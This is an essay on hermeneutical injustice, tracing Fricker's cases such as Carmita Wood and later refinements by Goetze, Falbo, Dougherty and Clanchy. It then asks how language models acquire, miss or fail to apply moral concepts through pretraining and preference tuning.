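# Hermeneutical injustice and gaps in the moral concepts of language models

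## What hermeneutical injustice is and how language models learn moral words

Hermeneutical injustice occurs when someone cannot make sense of an experience that matters to her, or cannot explain it to other people, in large part because her group had little say in shaping the words and ideas that her society uses to interpret experience. ("Hermeneutical" means having to do with interpretation.) The philosopher Miranda Fricker named it in *Powerlessness and Social Interpretation* (2006), and a year later she devoted a chapter of her book *Epistemic Injustice* to it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn moral words from text, and some groups wrote far more of that text than others, so a model may pick up the same gaps in its moral concepts.

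### Carmita Wood and Wendy Sanford

Fricker's best-known example is Carmita Wood, a Black single mother who took a job in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University in 1966. Five years later she became the first woman to hold the post of administrative assistant there, which brought her into regular contact with a distinguished professor who would not leave her alone. According to *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (Clanchy, 2023), which draws on earlier histories, he brushed against her breasts while reaching for papers and stood where she could see him jiggling a hand in his pocket. By 1974 the stress had given her chronic arm pain that several doctors could not relieve. She asked for a transfer, did not get one, and quit.

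Later that year Wood applied to the New York Department of Labor for unemployment benefits. An official asked why she had left Cornell. In the usual telling, she did not know how to describe what the professor had done and said only that her reasons were "personal". The department rejected her claim and then her appeal.

She turned to Lin Farley, a journalist and activist who had recently begun teaching a course on women and work at Cornell. Farley's students had spent the autumn comparing their experiences of jobs. Baker (2005) recounts in *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement* that Farley realized every one of them had already left or lost a job because of how men behaved there. With two friends, Susan Meyer and Karen Sauvigné, Farley founded a group called Working Women United and planned a speak-out, a meeting where women would describe what had happened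 to them at work. They needed a name for the subject to advertise the meeting and chose "sexual harassment", but the name took a while to settle. *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation* (Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné, 1975), a press release of 3 April, used the phrase only once, alongside "sexual exploitation", "sexual intimidation" and "sexual abuse". A month later about 275 women came to the speak-out, and some twenty of them testified.

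Fricker's other much-cited case is that of Wendy Sanford, who in the late 1960s joined a group of women sharing their experiences of what doctors now call postnatal depression. Sanford and her husband had both been blaming her for how she felt. In *Hermeneutical injustice and the problem of authority*, Romdenh-Romluc (2017) quotes Sanford's recollection that within forty-five minutes she saw that it "wasn't my personal deficiency", and that part of it was physiological and part was isolation.

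"Postnatal depression" is a moral concept as well as a medical one. As Romdenh-Romluc points out, a concept like this both picks out a set of feelings and classes them as a medical condition, which makes it appropriate to support the woman who has them and inappropriate to blame her. Before Sanford had the concept, she had both the feelings and guilt about them, and the guilt changed what the feelings were like.

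### What the definition requires

In her 2007 book, Fricker defined hermeneutical injustice as having "some significant area of one's social experience obscured from collective understanding" because of hermeneutical marginalization. In a 2017 chapter, she and the philosopher Katharine Jenkins described the victim as someone "frustrated in an attempt to render a significant social experience intelligible" to herself, to others or to both. Under this later definition, marginalization need only be a significant cause of the failure.

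The later wording covers a woman who understands her situation well but cannot communicate it. It also introduces the idea of an attempt, to which a case from the speak-out is relevant. *Speak-Out on Sexual Harassment of Women at Work* (1975), Working Women United's transcript of the day, includes an account by Louisa, an eighteen-year-old who had served beer to drunk students at a delicatessen. They jeered at her and spilled things so that she would have to clean up. She said she did not recognize this for what it was. She told herself that the job made her uptight, and she left. Louisa never tried to explain anything to an official. If she tried to make sense of it at all, she did so privately, and "uptight" was the best description she could find.

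That word illustrates what Fricker means when she writes that the powerless often have "at best ill-fitting meanings to draw on". People without the right concept usually have other words, but those words misrepresent the problem. Wood could have truthfully told the official that the professor made her uncomfortable, but it would have sounded like a minor complaint. She needed a hermeneutical resource, which is a shared word, concept or story that she could use and expect a stranger to understand. A conceptual gap is the absence of a fitting concept from these shared resources.

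A second speaker in the transcript, a secretary named Kate Harps, met the same kind of gap at work. After she stopped going out with her boss, he began to find fault with her typing, her punctuality and the colour of her jeans. She went to his superior, to the ombudsman and finally to a dean. The director of personnel asked whether her boss was touching her and, because he was not, saw nothing to discuss. The ombudsman and the dean advised everyone to behave professionally.

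An unintelligible experience counts only if it is significant, which on Fricker's account means that the person has an interest in its being intelligible to herself or to someone else. Wood had such an interest because she had children to feed and the benefits depended on her explanation. Clanchy infers that if New York had paid everybody a generous basic income, Wood would not have needed to make the official understand, and the hermeneutical injustice in that exchange would not have occurred, though the harassment still would have. Whether an experience is significant therefore depends partly on what institutions make people explain.

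Romdenh-Romluc sorts Fricker's examples by the harm that comes first. Sanford could not fully understand her own condition, and Wood could not communicate hers. The third example is the narrator of *A Boy's Own Story*, Edmund White's semi-autobiographical novel about growing up gay in the 1950s. He builds his sense of who he is from the only ideas about homosexuality he can find, nearly all of them hostile. Fricker calls these failures of understanding primary harms. Wood's lost income is a secondary harm because it follows from a primary one.

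The last condition, hermeneutical marginalization, matters most to the argument. A group is marginalized in this sense when others exclude it from the practices that create and spread interpretations of social life, or keep it in a subordinate place within them. Fricker has in mind professions such as journalism, politics, academia and law. Oliveira's *Hermeneutic Injustices* describes how concepts spread through such practices. At first only a few specialists used the concept of bacteria, and it spread to everybody because enough influential people found it useful. A concept that would mainly help people without influence spreads less easily, even if nobody tries to suppress it, because outsiders have little reason to adopt it.

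### Being disbelieved and not being understood

*Epistemic Injustice* (Fricker, 2007) is about two wrongs that are easy to confuse. Its first chapter, *Testimonial Injustice*, deals with speakers who get less credibility than they deserve because of a hearer's prejudice. The main example is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, on trial in Alabama in 1935 for raping a white girl. His lawyer proves that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled. The jurors convict him anyway. Fricker insists that they really do disbelieve him, rather than privately thinking him innocent, because prejudice has distorted their judgement itself.

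Testimonial injustice requires prejudice. Fricker imagines an ethicist who looks up a stranger on the web, wrongly concludes that he is a medic, and so gives too little weight to his opinions about moral philosophy. He receives less credibility than he deserves, but the ethicist has made an innocent mistake and done him no testimonial injustice. Fricker holds that the mistake would be merely stupid even if the search was careless.

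The official who dealt with Wood may have had no such prejudice and may have believed everything she managed to say, which is why the two wrongs need to be separated. Fricker (2017), in *Evolving concepts of epistemic injustice*, stresses that in hermeneutical injustice a hearer might try in earnest to understand and still fail, because the two people do not share enough concepts. Testimonial injustice starts with a biased judgement about a speaker, whereas hermeneutical injustice comes from a background inequality in people's chances to contribute to shared meanings, which courtesy between speaker and hearer will not remove.

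Wood seems to have experienced both kinds of injustice. In August 1975, when the phrase was already in print, she wrote in *Woman Alone*, a short piece for the group's newsletter, that some people, including some she had admired and trusted, thought she had made the whole thing up (Wood, 1975). They understood the accusation well enough. If they rejected it because of prejudice against women who make such accusations, that was testimonial injustice.

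### Two hard cases for the definition

Wood's professor presumably had no concept of sexual harassment either, so he could not have properly described what he was doing to her. Yet it would be perverse to call him a victim. He does not meet the conditions for hermeneutical injustice because he had no interest in making his conduct intelligible and was better off while it stayed vague.

The professor arguably had reason to want to know that he was doing serious wrong, and the gap that hid this from him had the same origin as the gap that silenced Wood, namely women's marginalization. Read strictly, the 2017 wording might therefore count him as a victim. Fricker excludes him through a further requirement, implicit in the definition and stated elsewhere, that the victim must belong to the group whose marginalization caused the gap. Clanchy wants to drop this requirement on the ground that some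 genuine victims don't meet it. Anyone who agrees has to rely on interest and harm alone to exclude the professor. These are probably enough, since he did not lose his income by failing to understand himself.

The other case is a patient with a disease that medicine does not yet understand. Doctors cannot diagnose him, he gets no suitable care, and his family may suspect him of malingering. He cannot make a significant experience intelligible, and he suffers for it. Fricker nevertheless calls this bad luck, because the gap comes from the limits of medical knowledge and not from anyone's exclusion from the making of meanings.

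Sanford's case is more like the patient's than it first seemed. She also had a condition she could not name, and she took the blame for it. The cases differ in why the name was missing. Sanford suffered an injustice if it was missing because women had little influence over which complaints medicine took seriously, but she was merely unlucky if researchers had not yet identified the condition. Which of these is true can be hard to establish. The philosopher Kristie Dotson has contested Fricker's verdict on the patient, and others have since argued that ill people do suffer hermeneutical injustices.

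### Did Wood understand what had happened to her?

In her 2007 book, Fricker claims that Wood was unable to explain the harassment to the official and was also hindered from understanding it herself. The first claim is relatively uncontroversial, but several commentators, including Rebecca Mason and José Medina, reject the second. They argue that Wood sought help from Lin Farley and a feminist group, which she would have been unlikely to do if she had no idea what had been done to her. Clanchy accepts this argument.

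The documents of 1975 mostly favour the critics. In the April press release, Wood described the behaviour in ordinary words, such as "leering" and "pinching", and compared it to poor lighting and bad ventilation as something no worker should have to accept. This is not conclusive, because she had already been talking to Farley's group. Her remarks at the speak-out are stronger evidence. The event had "sexual harassment" in its title and the room was full of sympathetic women, but Wood told them that she could not talk about her own case that day because it was "too heavy". She had the concept and still could not describe the episodes. Shame may also have silenced her in front of the official, in which case a missing concept only partly explains why she said so little.

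Wood does seem to have lacked one piece of understanding. She knew that the professor was wronging her, but not that his behavior was part of a pattern. "I thought I was alone," she said at the same meeting. Farley similarly admitted that, before the group began comparing experiences, she would have taken such men for isolated bad characters. A concept that covers a pattern is more useful in an argument with an official than a description of what one man did.

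Fricker's stronger claim fits some of the other women better. Harps had thought the trouble with her boss was her own inability to cope. Wood's daughter, Angela Faust, was listening to the women at an organizing meeting when she realized that her business partner had been treating her the way they described.

The usual story attributes the word "personal" to Wood, but the press release by Farley and colleagues attributed it to the state's unemployment service. According to the release, the service had found her reasons "personal" and "non-compelling" and had ruled that sexual harassment was not good cause for leaving a job. If that is accurate, the agency knew at least roughly what had happened and decided that it did not matter. The case would then be less an example of a missing concept than of an institution misclassifying a complaint it had heard. But activists wrote the release to win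 support, and they may have used their new phrase, "sexual harassment", to describe a refusal that was originally vaguer. Either way, "personal" was the available category, and it did not help Wood. Federal judges used it too. Baker counts six district courts that ruled on such cases between 1974 and 1976, and all but one held that the harassment was not sex discrimination, reasoning that the problem was personal and isolated.

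### Earlier versions of the idea

Three of the six women who brought those lawsuits were Black, and the first decision, in Paulette Barnes's case, came in August 1974, months before the group at Cornell chose the term "sexual harassment". According to Baker, their experience of race discrimination helped them see sexual demands at work as discrimination too, and they drew on racial harassment law to argue this. This history counts against the simple account that nobody had the idea until the Cornell group named it. Goetze (2018), in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, discusses the general objection that Fricker overlooks groups that have already developed their own interpretations.

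Fricker had predecessors in theory as well. Clanchy traces the idea to 1892, when the Black educator and writer Anna Julia Cooper blamed white men's dominance in the "world of thought" for inaccurate and unfair accounts of Black women's condition. This is very nearly Fricker's fourth condition. Later, the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins described "controlling images", stereotypes that make racism, sexism and poverty look like natural parts of everyday life. Socialist feminists such as Sheila Rowbotham explained similar barriers as ideology or false consciousness. The 1970s campaign for wages for housework was partly a fight over a concept, because most people saw housework as an expression of femininity and the campaign's members wanted them to see it as labour that society imposed on women.

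Fricker acknowledges the idea's socialist origins. She says she wanted a more concrete tool, one that did not depend on the Marxist picture of a class with a privileged view of society or reduce knowledge to power. If knowing something were only a matter of having the power to count as knowing it, no one could be wronged by being treated as ignorant.

### Where a language model gets its moral words

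A language model is a program that continues text. Developers build it in stages, and the first and largest is pretraining. They collect an enormous body of writing, from web pages, books, articles, forums and computer code, and cut it into pieces, each a word or part of a word. Given a stretch of this text, the model assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the piece that actually came next more probable. It repeats this across trillions of pieces.

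At this stage, the model learns about "harassment" or "betrayal" from how people used those words in text, including which events they applied them to, what they said next, and whom they blamed. It has no list of moral concepts to learn from, and any dictionary definitions in its training data are just more text.

A language model trained only on text from before 1975 would have learned the words "sexual" and "harassment", and it could describe a professor's groping, much as Wood could. But nothing in its training text would group such descriptions under a single name or connect that name to a legal claim. Given the opening of a benefits form and the words "I left my job for", the model would very likely continue with "personal reasons", because that is what people wrote.

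Current language models are trained on a great deal of text about sexual harassment because journalists, lawyers and academics have written so much about it since 1975. Fricker identified these professions as the makers of shared meanings. People contribute less to the training data if they wrote little, wrote in languages that developers collected little of, or talked to each other without writing anything down. Developers also filter the text they collect, and their rules about which pages to keep affect whose usage the model learns from.

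A model that has only been pretrained will continue a question with more questions as readily as with an answer. Developers therefore usually train it next on examples of good replies, and then use preference tuning. In a common version, the model produces two or more answers to the same request and a rater picks the best one. Raters are often contractors who follow the company's written guidelines. Because human rating is slow and expensive, developers typically train a second model to predict the raters' choices, or instruct one to judge answers by a set of written principles, and use it to score answers in bulk. They then adjust the first model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

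Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot that her former boyfriend is now punishing her at work, that he criticizes her typing and her clothes, and that he has never touched her. The chatbot might tell her that this may be harassment and explain how to complain, or it might advise both of them to behave professionally. After pretraining, the model can give either answer, and the raters' choices help determine which one she gets. Raters who shared the outlook of Harps's ombudsman would choose the second, and after enough such choices the model would tend to give her that answer, even though the word "harassment" appeared often in its training text.

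## Missing, ignored and crowded-out concepts

A chatbot can have the concept of harassment and still not apply it, as when its training text uses the word many thousands of times but it responds to a case of harassment by telling both parties to behave professionally. In Fricker's account, Carmita Wood faced a different problem, because nobody had the concept she needed. Since 2007, philosophers have distinguished several ways in which people can go without the help of a concept they need, and these call for different remedies.

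In the simplest case, neither the person, nor her group, nor anyone she might turn to has the concept. Clear examples are scarce. Wood is a doubtful one, since Paulette Barnes was already in court. A better one is the dissatisfaction common among American women that the writer Betty Friedan described in 1963 and called "the problem that has no name". Clanchy notes that, for Friedan, the missing name was part of the problem. In 1982 bell hooks replied that Friedan's "women" were implicitly white and middle-class, so her description hid the different problems of working-class women and women of colour. A new concept can therefore help one group describe its experience while making it harder to notice that another group still lacks the concepts it needs.

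### Concepts that stay inside one group

Many marginalized groups have good words for what happens to them. Mason thought that Fricker had overlooked this, and that a gap in the vocabulary of the powerful doesn't necessarily leave anyone else confused. Concept Cartography's online glossary entry *non dominant hermeneutical resources* quotes Mason's conclusion that such gaps "do not necessarily result in hermeneutical injustice".

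Medina and Dotson made related complaints, and Goetze traces the dispute to Fricker's phrase "the collective hermeneutical resource". Medina took it to mean the combined concepts of all groups. On his reading, a group that has worked out a concept for its own experience has closed the gap, and its members cannot suffer hermeneutical injustice even if no outsider understands them. Mason and Dotson took the phrase to mean the only stock of concepts there is. That would mean no group could have a concept that others lack, which is plainly false.

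Fricker (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and The Preservation of Ignorance*, replied that she had meant neither. The collective resource contains only meanings that "just about anyone can draw upon" and expect just about anyone else to understand, so it is the overlap of the groups' vocabularies, not their sum. She pointed out that a couple of years after the Cornell meetings, feminists could readily name sexual harassment among themselves, but still risked not being understood when they had to explain it to an employer.

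Her example of a group in this position is Black Commonwealth citizens who moved to Britain after the Second World War. They understood their struggle as one for rights they held as British citizens, while white Britons often saw only a question of whether to accept newcomers. Both sides knew the word "citizen", so comparing their vocabularies would have revealed no gap. But most white Britons lacked the idea that the word covered these people.

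For a concept absent from the overlap, Goetze asks whether the person has it, whether her own group has it, and whether some other group has it. These three yes-or-no questions give eight combinations. Goetze assumes that all members of a group know whatever the group knows, which rules out two combinations and leaves six.

| Goetze's name | The person | Her own group | Another group | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
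| Effacement | no | no | no | Wood before the Cornell meetings |
| Isolation | yes | no | no | The last survivor of an Indigenous culture, whose neighbours do not grasp what hunting means to him |
| Separation | no | no | yes | Wendy Sanford before she met feminists who knew about postnatal depression |
| Ghettoization | yes | yes | no | Black Commonwealth citizens in post-war Britain |
| Exportation | yes | no | yes | An imagined Sanford, whose conservative husband says that feminists put ideas in her head |
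| Obstruction | yes | yes | yes | An imagined later Sanford, now a feminist, facing people who still resist the idea |

Only effacement and separation leave the person herself without understanding. In the other four, she knows what is happening but cannot communicate it, although the lone survivor may gradually lose his understanding of concepts that nobody around him uses. Sanford's three rows show how one woman's position can change as she moves between groups, since a concept can reach strangers before it reaches her own family. Goetze uses this to argue against Fricker's single scale, which runs from "maximal" cases, where nobody understands, to "minimal" ones, where nearly everybody does.

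### Refusing to learn a concept

*Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice* (Pohlhaus, 2012) described wilful hermeneutical ignorance, in which members of a dominant group refuse to use concepts that a marginalized group has already developed. They have less excuse than outsiders who have never encountered the concepts. Pohlhaus develops the idea from the trial of Tom Robinson, which Fricker had treated as prejudice about one man's credibility.

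Robinson's testimony in the novel illustrates the difference. He tells the court that he did chores for his accuser because he felt sorry for her, and the prosecutor treats the answer as an outrage. To understand Robinson's answer, a juror would need the idea that a Black man might pity a white woman. Everyone in the segregated gallery would have understood that idea easily, and the jurors could have learned it by listening.

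Dotson calls the wrong that such a refusal does to the speakers "contributory injustice." Falbo (2022) explains in *Hermeneutical Injustice* that members of a dominant group commit it when they rely on prejudiced concepts even though marginalized people have already developed more accurate ones. The speakers understand themselves but lose their chance to contribute to everyone else's understanding. Falbo also reports Luvell Anderson's argument that people can remove a concept from circulation. His example is "postracial" politics, whose proponents ask everyone to move beyond the concept of race while people of colour still need it to describe their experiences.

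People who lack a concept and people who refuse to accept it can look alike at first. An employer in 1977 who said he did not see what was wrong with a manager's behaviour might have been puzzled or stalling, and the way to find out was to explain it to him patiently and see what he did next. Refusing a new concept is not always wilful ignorance, because some new concepts are bad. Goetze asks hearers to understand an unfamiliar interpretation before they criticize it, but does not ask them to accept it uncritically.

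### When a distorting concept wins

Chanel Miller had the concept of rape, and so did everyone she spoke to. Brock Turner, a student swimmer at Stanford, sexually assaulted her behind a dumpster while she was unconscious. Even after a court convicted him, some of his supporters would not call him a rapist. Turner's father wrote to the judge about his son's swimming, schoolwork and friendships. A childhood friend wrote that rape on campuses "isn't always because people are rapists" and contrasted Turner with a man who kidnaps a woman on the way to her car. The judge sentenced Turner to six months in jail, and he served three.

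Falbo argues that a second concept, "golden boy", kept people from seeing the man as a rapist. The term suggests a popular, athletic, privileged young man who can do no wrong, while newspapers and television tend to portray rapists as creeps, loners and monsters. The philosopher Kate Manne describes the resulting inference: golden boys are not rapists, this man is a golden boy, so he is not a rapist. The argument is valid, but its first premise is false. The two terms are compatible in meaning, but social convention can still set concepts against each other. Falbo borrows an example from the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who notes that red and green are opposites on a traffic light but go together at Christmas.

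Falbo calls "golden boy" a distorting concept. It can lead people to reject a more accurate concept or keep them from considering it. This is possible because having a concept is different from applying it correctly. Someone can know what fruit is and still be surprised that an avocado is one. Falbo therefore distinguishes "negative" hermeneutical injustice, which comes from a missing concept, from "positive" hermeneutical injustice, which comes from a distorting one.

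Turner's short sentence is relatively weak evidence for this, since a judge can believe that a man is a rapist and still be lenient. The friend's letter is better evidence because it nearly concedes the rape without calling Turner a "rapist". In a 2017 case, prosecutors charged a sixteen-year-old who had filmed himself having sex with a heavily drunk girl and sent the video to his friends with a message in which he called it "rape". Even so, the judge refused to let prosecutors try him as an adult and gave weight to his prospects, noting that he came from a good family, was an Eagle Scout and would probably get into a good college.

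Falbo takes such cases to show that hermeneutical injustice does not require a gap. Clanchy (2023), in *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?*, replies that Fricker uses "gap" more broadly, for any situation in which a speaker has only ill-fitting concepts. Clanchy draws on the philosopher Rachel Fraser to define "ill-fitting". A concept fits badly to the extent that the inferences a particular hearer is likely to draw to and from it include ones that damage the speaker's interests, or leave out ones that would serve them. Inferences are likely when they take little effort and people around the hearer accept them. "Rapist" fitted Miller's purpose badly because some of her hearers so easily inferred "not a rapist" from "champion swimmer".

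On Fraser's definition, Miller's case does involve a gap, and the disagreement with Fricker is partly about what the word "gap" means. The distinction between missing and distorting concepts is still useful, because a new word might have got Wood her benefits but would not have helped Miller.

### Silence and isolation

A familiar, uncontested concept can also be of little use if people are not allowed to mention it. Clanchy's list of groups that philosophers have counted as victims of hermeneutical injustice includes women who menstruate in cultures where the subject is taboo, a case Charlie Crerar put forward in 2016. Suppose a factory worker in such a culture needs longer breaks because of severe period pain. She knows what is wrong, and her supervisor has the concept too. No stereotype competes with it, and he has not refused to learn anything. But she can only say that she is "unwell",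 he concludes that she is lazy, and neither can correct the misunderstanding without breaking the taboo.

Shame can have a similar effect, and it may have helped to silence Wood. Susan Brownmiller's memoir of the women's movement, quoted in *Hermeneutical injustice* (Romdenh-Romluc, 2016), describes Wood as "ashamed and embarrassed" in front of the investigator.

In all these cases the obstacle is spread across a society. Fricker thought it had to be, writing that "no agent perpetrates hermeneutical injustice". Dougherty (2023) disagrees in *Toward an Agential Conception of Hermeneutical Injustice*, drawing on experience as a volunteer at a domestic violence shelter. Dougherty imagines Clare, whose wife Sarah threatens her and throws things but has never injured her. Sarah has moved the couple across the country, monitors Clare's calls and messages, and controls whom she sees. Clare has seen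 advertisements for domestic violence agencies, but she tells herself that Sarah had a bad day at work, or that she must have provoked Sarah.

Common myths about domestic abuse partly mislead Clare. Katharine Jenkins has listed these myths, which include the beliefs that abuse is always physical, that only men commit it and that a genuine victim would leave at once. No one person is to blame for them. But a friend could have told Clare that abuse need not leave bruises, and Sarah has left her with no friend to ask. Sarah need not intend to keep Clare from recognising the abuse. On Dougherty's account, it is enough that she isolates Clare on purpose, even if she has never thought of herself as abusive.

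Clare's case would support the argument better without the myths, which had misled her before the isolation made any difference. Dougherty's other main example, Abby Stein, has less of this problem. Stein is a trans woman who grew up in a Hasidic community in Brooklyn without English or the internet, and she had no name for what she felt. As an adult she borrowed a tablet and searched for "boy turn into girl". If we count trans people as her group, then her group had the concept and she did not, which is one of the combinations that Goetze dropped. But a whole community isolated her, so her case is less clearly an example of wrongdoing by an individual.

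Organizations can also isolate people. Dougherty cites Kimberlé Crenshaw's account of a shelter that turned away a Latina woman because her English was not good enough for its group therapy, and would not let her son translate. This denied her both a bed and the conversations in which residents learn to describe what happened to them.

### Too narrow and too wide

Romdenh-Romluc argues that Fricker's definition has two opposite faults. One is that it leaves out people it should cover, such as Joe, the main character of Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*. A man called Jed Parry follows Joe, telephones him at all hours and wants to convert him to his religion. When Joe rings the police, the officer works through a list of questions, asking whether Parry has hurt him, threatened him or tried to blackmail him. Parry has not, so the officer says it is not a police matter and adds that the country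 has religious freedom. Parry's behaviour later escalates to attempted murder.

Fricker counts Joe as a victim of hermeneutical injustice, but her definition requires marginalization, and Joe is an educated, white, straight, middle-class man. He also works as a science journalist, one of the professions that shape shared meanings. Men who suffer rape or domestic violence raise the same problem for her definition when ideas about masculinity keep others from understanding them.

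The definition also covers people it should exclude. In Britain, the men who bait badgers and fight dogs are typically white and working-class, and they face obstacles to entering law or journalism. They regard their sport as a tradition that holds a community together, but other people call it barbaric, and they risk prison for it. The English Defence League, an anti-Muslim street movement founded in 2009, draws on much the same part of the population and describes itself as a human rights organization. Its members want others to see them that way and suffer when others do not. Both groups seem to meet Fricker's conditions for hermeneutical injustice, which Romdenh-Romluc finds deeply counterintuitive.

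She argues that the definition rests on two conflicting ideas. On the first, the wrong is unequal power over meanings, regardless of what the powerless would say if they had their turn. On the second, the wrong is that meanings that ought to be in circulation are missing. Adding the second idea as an extra condition would exclude the League's case but would not help with Joe's, and someone would have to decide which meanings ought to be in circulation. Truth is a poor guide to that when the facts depend partly on society. For example, if what counts as mental illness depends on a culture's norms, gay people in the 1950s who denied that they were ill were saying something false by the norms of the day. Harm is not a much better guide, because reasonable people disagree about how to weigh it against benefits.

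Clanchy deals with the first fault by dropping the requirement that the victim belong to the marginalized group. Joe's difficulty may then be unjust because of what caused it. The word "stalking" first appeared in print for something other than hunting animals in 1976, when *The Washington Post* used it to describe the serial killer known as Son of Sam. Reviewers then applied it to slasher films. California passed the first American law against stalking in 1990, after a fan murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer, and every other state had copied it by the end of 1993. Men drove most of these developments, although most victims of stalking are women, and Clanchy thinks the resulting concept suited horror films and celebrities better than ordinary victims. A police officer who had learned this concept could easily conclude that nobody was stalking Joe. On this account, Joe is harmed indirectly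 by the exclusion of women from shaping the concept.

This explanation of one fictional policeman is conjecture, and most of the history is American. But Clanchy's second example doesn't depend on it. Smith resigns from a New England university in the early 1970s after his boss sexually harasses him. An investigator rejects his claim for benefits because neither of them has the concept of sexual harassment, which Wood also lacked. It would be odd to say that Wood suffered an injustice but Smith only had bad luck.

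The second fault remains, since dropping a condition cannot make a definition stricter. Fraser's account of ill-fitting concepts might help, because it counts only interests that a person ought to avow, and an interest in passing off hostility to Muslims as human rights work is presumably not one of them. But applying that test requires the judgement about content that Romdenh-Romluc doubted anyone could make neutrally. She is probably right, though it is hard to see how a theory of injustice could do without such judgements. Her worry that accepting the League as victims would oblige us to spread its ideas seems less serious, because a society can let more working-class men into journalism and law without adopting the League's view of Islam.

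### The interest in not being understood

Clanchy also challenges the assumption that people always gain when others understand them. An opacity interest is a person's interest in someone else not understanding something about her, to the point of holding a false belief. Many trans women, for example, have an interest in strangers not realizing that they are trans. The philosopher Talia Mae Bettcher describes a trap in which people call trans women deceivers if they find out later and pretenders if they could tell all along. The men who killed Gwen Araujo in California in 2002 said at their trial that she had deceived them. Even without violence, a woman everyone notices loses the ordinary relief of blending in.

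Efforts to spread understanding can harm this interest. In 2014 *Time* put the actress Laverne Cox on its cover and welcomed a new openness about trans lives. The activist Miss Major Griffin-Gracy later said that murders and beatings of trans women had increased since then, because people who could not reach Cox attacked women they could reach. Clanchy adds that publicity makes strangers more likely to wonder whether the person in front of them is trans. These mechanisms are plausible and have testimony behind them, but that testimony doesn't show how much violence the publicity caused. The interest exists whether or not such violence is increasing.

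More tentatively, Clanchy describes an interest in not being classified as a kind of person at all. The critic Roland Barthes, who was homosexual, seems to have disliked others reading his words as signs of his homosexuality, because they could then use the label to explain everything else about him. A chatbot may therefore go against a user's wishes by supplying the accurate concept for what they described.

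### Which failures could a language model have?

Current language models learn from a large share of all published text, so they should rarely have the problem Fricker began with, a missing concept, when the concept is already in print. Even a fairly new term such as "agender" (having no gender) appears in that text, along with articles that explain it. Models are more likely to lack concepts that nobody has yet formed, concepts that people pass on only in speech, and perhaps some that are not verbal. *What Are Hermeneutical Resources?* draws from Simone de Beauvoir, Iris Marion Young and others the idea that bodily practices and ways of carrying oneself also help people interpret their lives. Text contains, at most, descriptions of these.

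The isolating abuser also has no close counterpart inside a model, though the developer does decide what the model reads. A chatbot matters to Clare mainly as something she could consult, provided that Sarah is not reading her messages. Refusal, distortion, taboo and concepts that stay local are more serious candidates, because they can all occur even when the concept is in the training text.

A local concept may appear in thousands of documents and still be missing from a model's ordinary answers. The model might define the term correctly when asked but not use it when a user describes the experience in plain words. The British case suggests a subtler problem, where the model uses a common word such as "citizen" but follows the majority's habits about who counts as one.

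"Wilful" ignorance implies a motive. There is no need to attribute one to a model, but its developers and raters do have motives. If they mark down answers that use a marginalized group's term, they train the model to give a worse description when it could have given a better one, which is close to what Dotson describes. Distortion can happen without anyone intending it. If journalists seldom wrote "rapist" about scholarship athletes, a model could pick up the pattern. A rule against sexual content, which a developer might adopt for good reasons, could work like a taboo, so that a woman who describes an assault gets a vague reply from a model that could have named it. All four failures may look the same to the user, so one evasive answer is not enough to tell which of them produced it.

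## What it means for a language model to lack a moral concept

People can mean different things when they say that a language model "has" or "lacks" a moral concept. A model may define a concept well but miss an obvious case of it, so someone who says the model has the concept and someone who says it doesn't may both be right.

### Four tests for a concept

In an invented case, Nadia writes to a chatbot about her husband. He checks the mileage on her car against the trips she says she has made, keeps her bank card and asks for receipts. She has stopped seeing her sister because he says the sister stirs things up. Last week she came home forty minutes late, and he did not speak to her for two days. He has never hit her. Her account fits the concept of coercive control, a sustained pattern of surveillance, isolation and rule-setting by which one partner restricts the other's freedom.

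The easiest thing to test is whether a model can explain a concept. For example, a tester can ask it what coercive control is and check the reply against a textbook. A current model would very probably pass, because charities and lawyers have published many explanations for it to learn from.

Recognition means applying a moral concept to a case whose description does not name the concept. Asking a model whether Nadia's account is an example of coercive control does not test recognition, because the question supplies the term and the model only has to match it to the facts.

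In the case of choice, the model has to pick a description without anyone supplying the term. When Nadia asks why her husband is like this, the chatbot might answer that he is controlling her. It might instead say that he is anxious, that the couple has a problem with trust, or that they should work on communication. These rival descriptions are all common in the training text, and each may be partly true. Nadia sees only the description the chatbot gives her.

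Uptake means acting on a concept after applying it. Suppose the chatbot has told Nadia that her marriage looks like coercive control, and she then asks for a weekly timetable that will get her home on time. If it writes a cheerful timetable with tips on punctuality, it has failed to act on the concept. But refusing is not clearly better, because being on time may keep her safe this week. A good reply might include the timetable and a way to reach a domestic abuse service from a phone her husband doesn't check. A request from her husband would test uptake more clearly. If he asks for a spreadsheet that flags mismatches between her stated trips and the car's mileage, the chatbot should decline.

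Success on one test does not guarantee success on another. Many people use the word "irony" well but define it badly. Lin Farley's students at Cornell could see what their experiences had in common before anyone had named it. A crude filter that blocked every request to track a wife would keep the husband from getting his spreadsheet even if the model had never classified the marriage.

There is a little evidence that language models can explain a concept but fail to use it where it is relevant. Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, discusses four concepts of the Akan people of West Africa. *Okra* is what gives life to the body, *sunsum* is an activating principle in the person, *mogya* is blood understood as a human being's social nature, and *ntoro* is a spiritual inheritance from the father. Mollema grants that language models can define these words.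 But in July 2025 he asked ChatGPT four plain questions, including what gives life to the body and how fatherhood shapes children, and reports that none of the answers used any of the four concepts.

This is a small trial of one chatbot on one day, and nothing in the questions suggested that an Akan person was asking. A Ghanaian doctor might also talk about oxygen if a stranger asked what gives life to the body. A better trial would describe a situation that Akan speakers would usually explain with *sunsum*, make the setting clear, and leave out the word.

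### Understanding and reference

A model could pass any of these tests without understanding much. It may explain a concept well by mostly repeating a paragraph from its training text. Recognizing the concept in a new case is better evidence, but the model may be responding to surface cues, such as receipts and an estranged sister, that often appear in leaflets about abuse. Testers can check for this by changing the cues while keeping the pattern, or by removing the pattern while keeping the cues. For example, the concept no longer fits if Nadia and her husband run a shop and check each other's receipts for the tax return.

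Failures are also ambiguous, because uptake reveals very little about why a model behaves as it does. A chatbot that passes a test of recognition but fails one of choice may have the concept but have learned from its developer's preference tuning to avoid diagnosing marriages.

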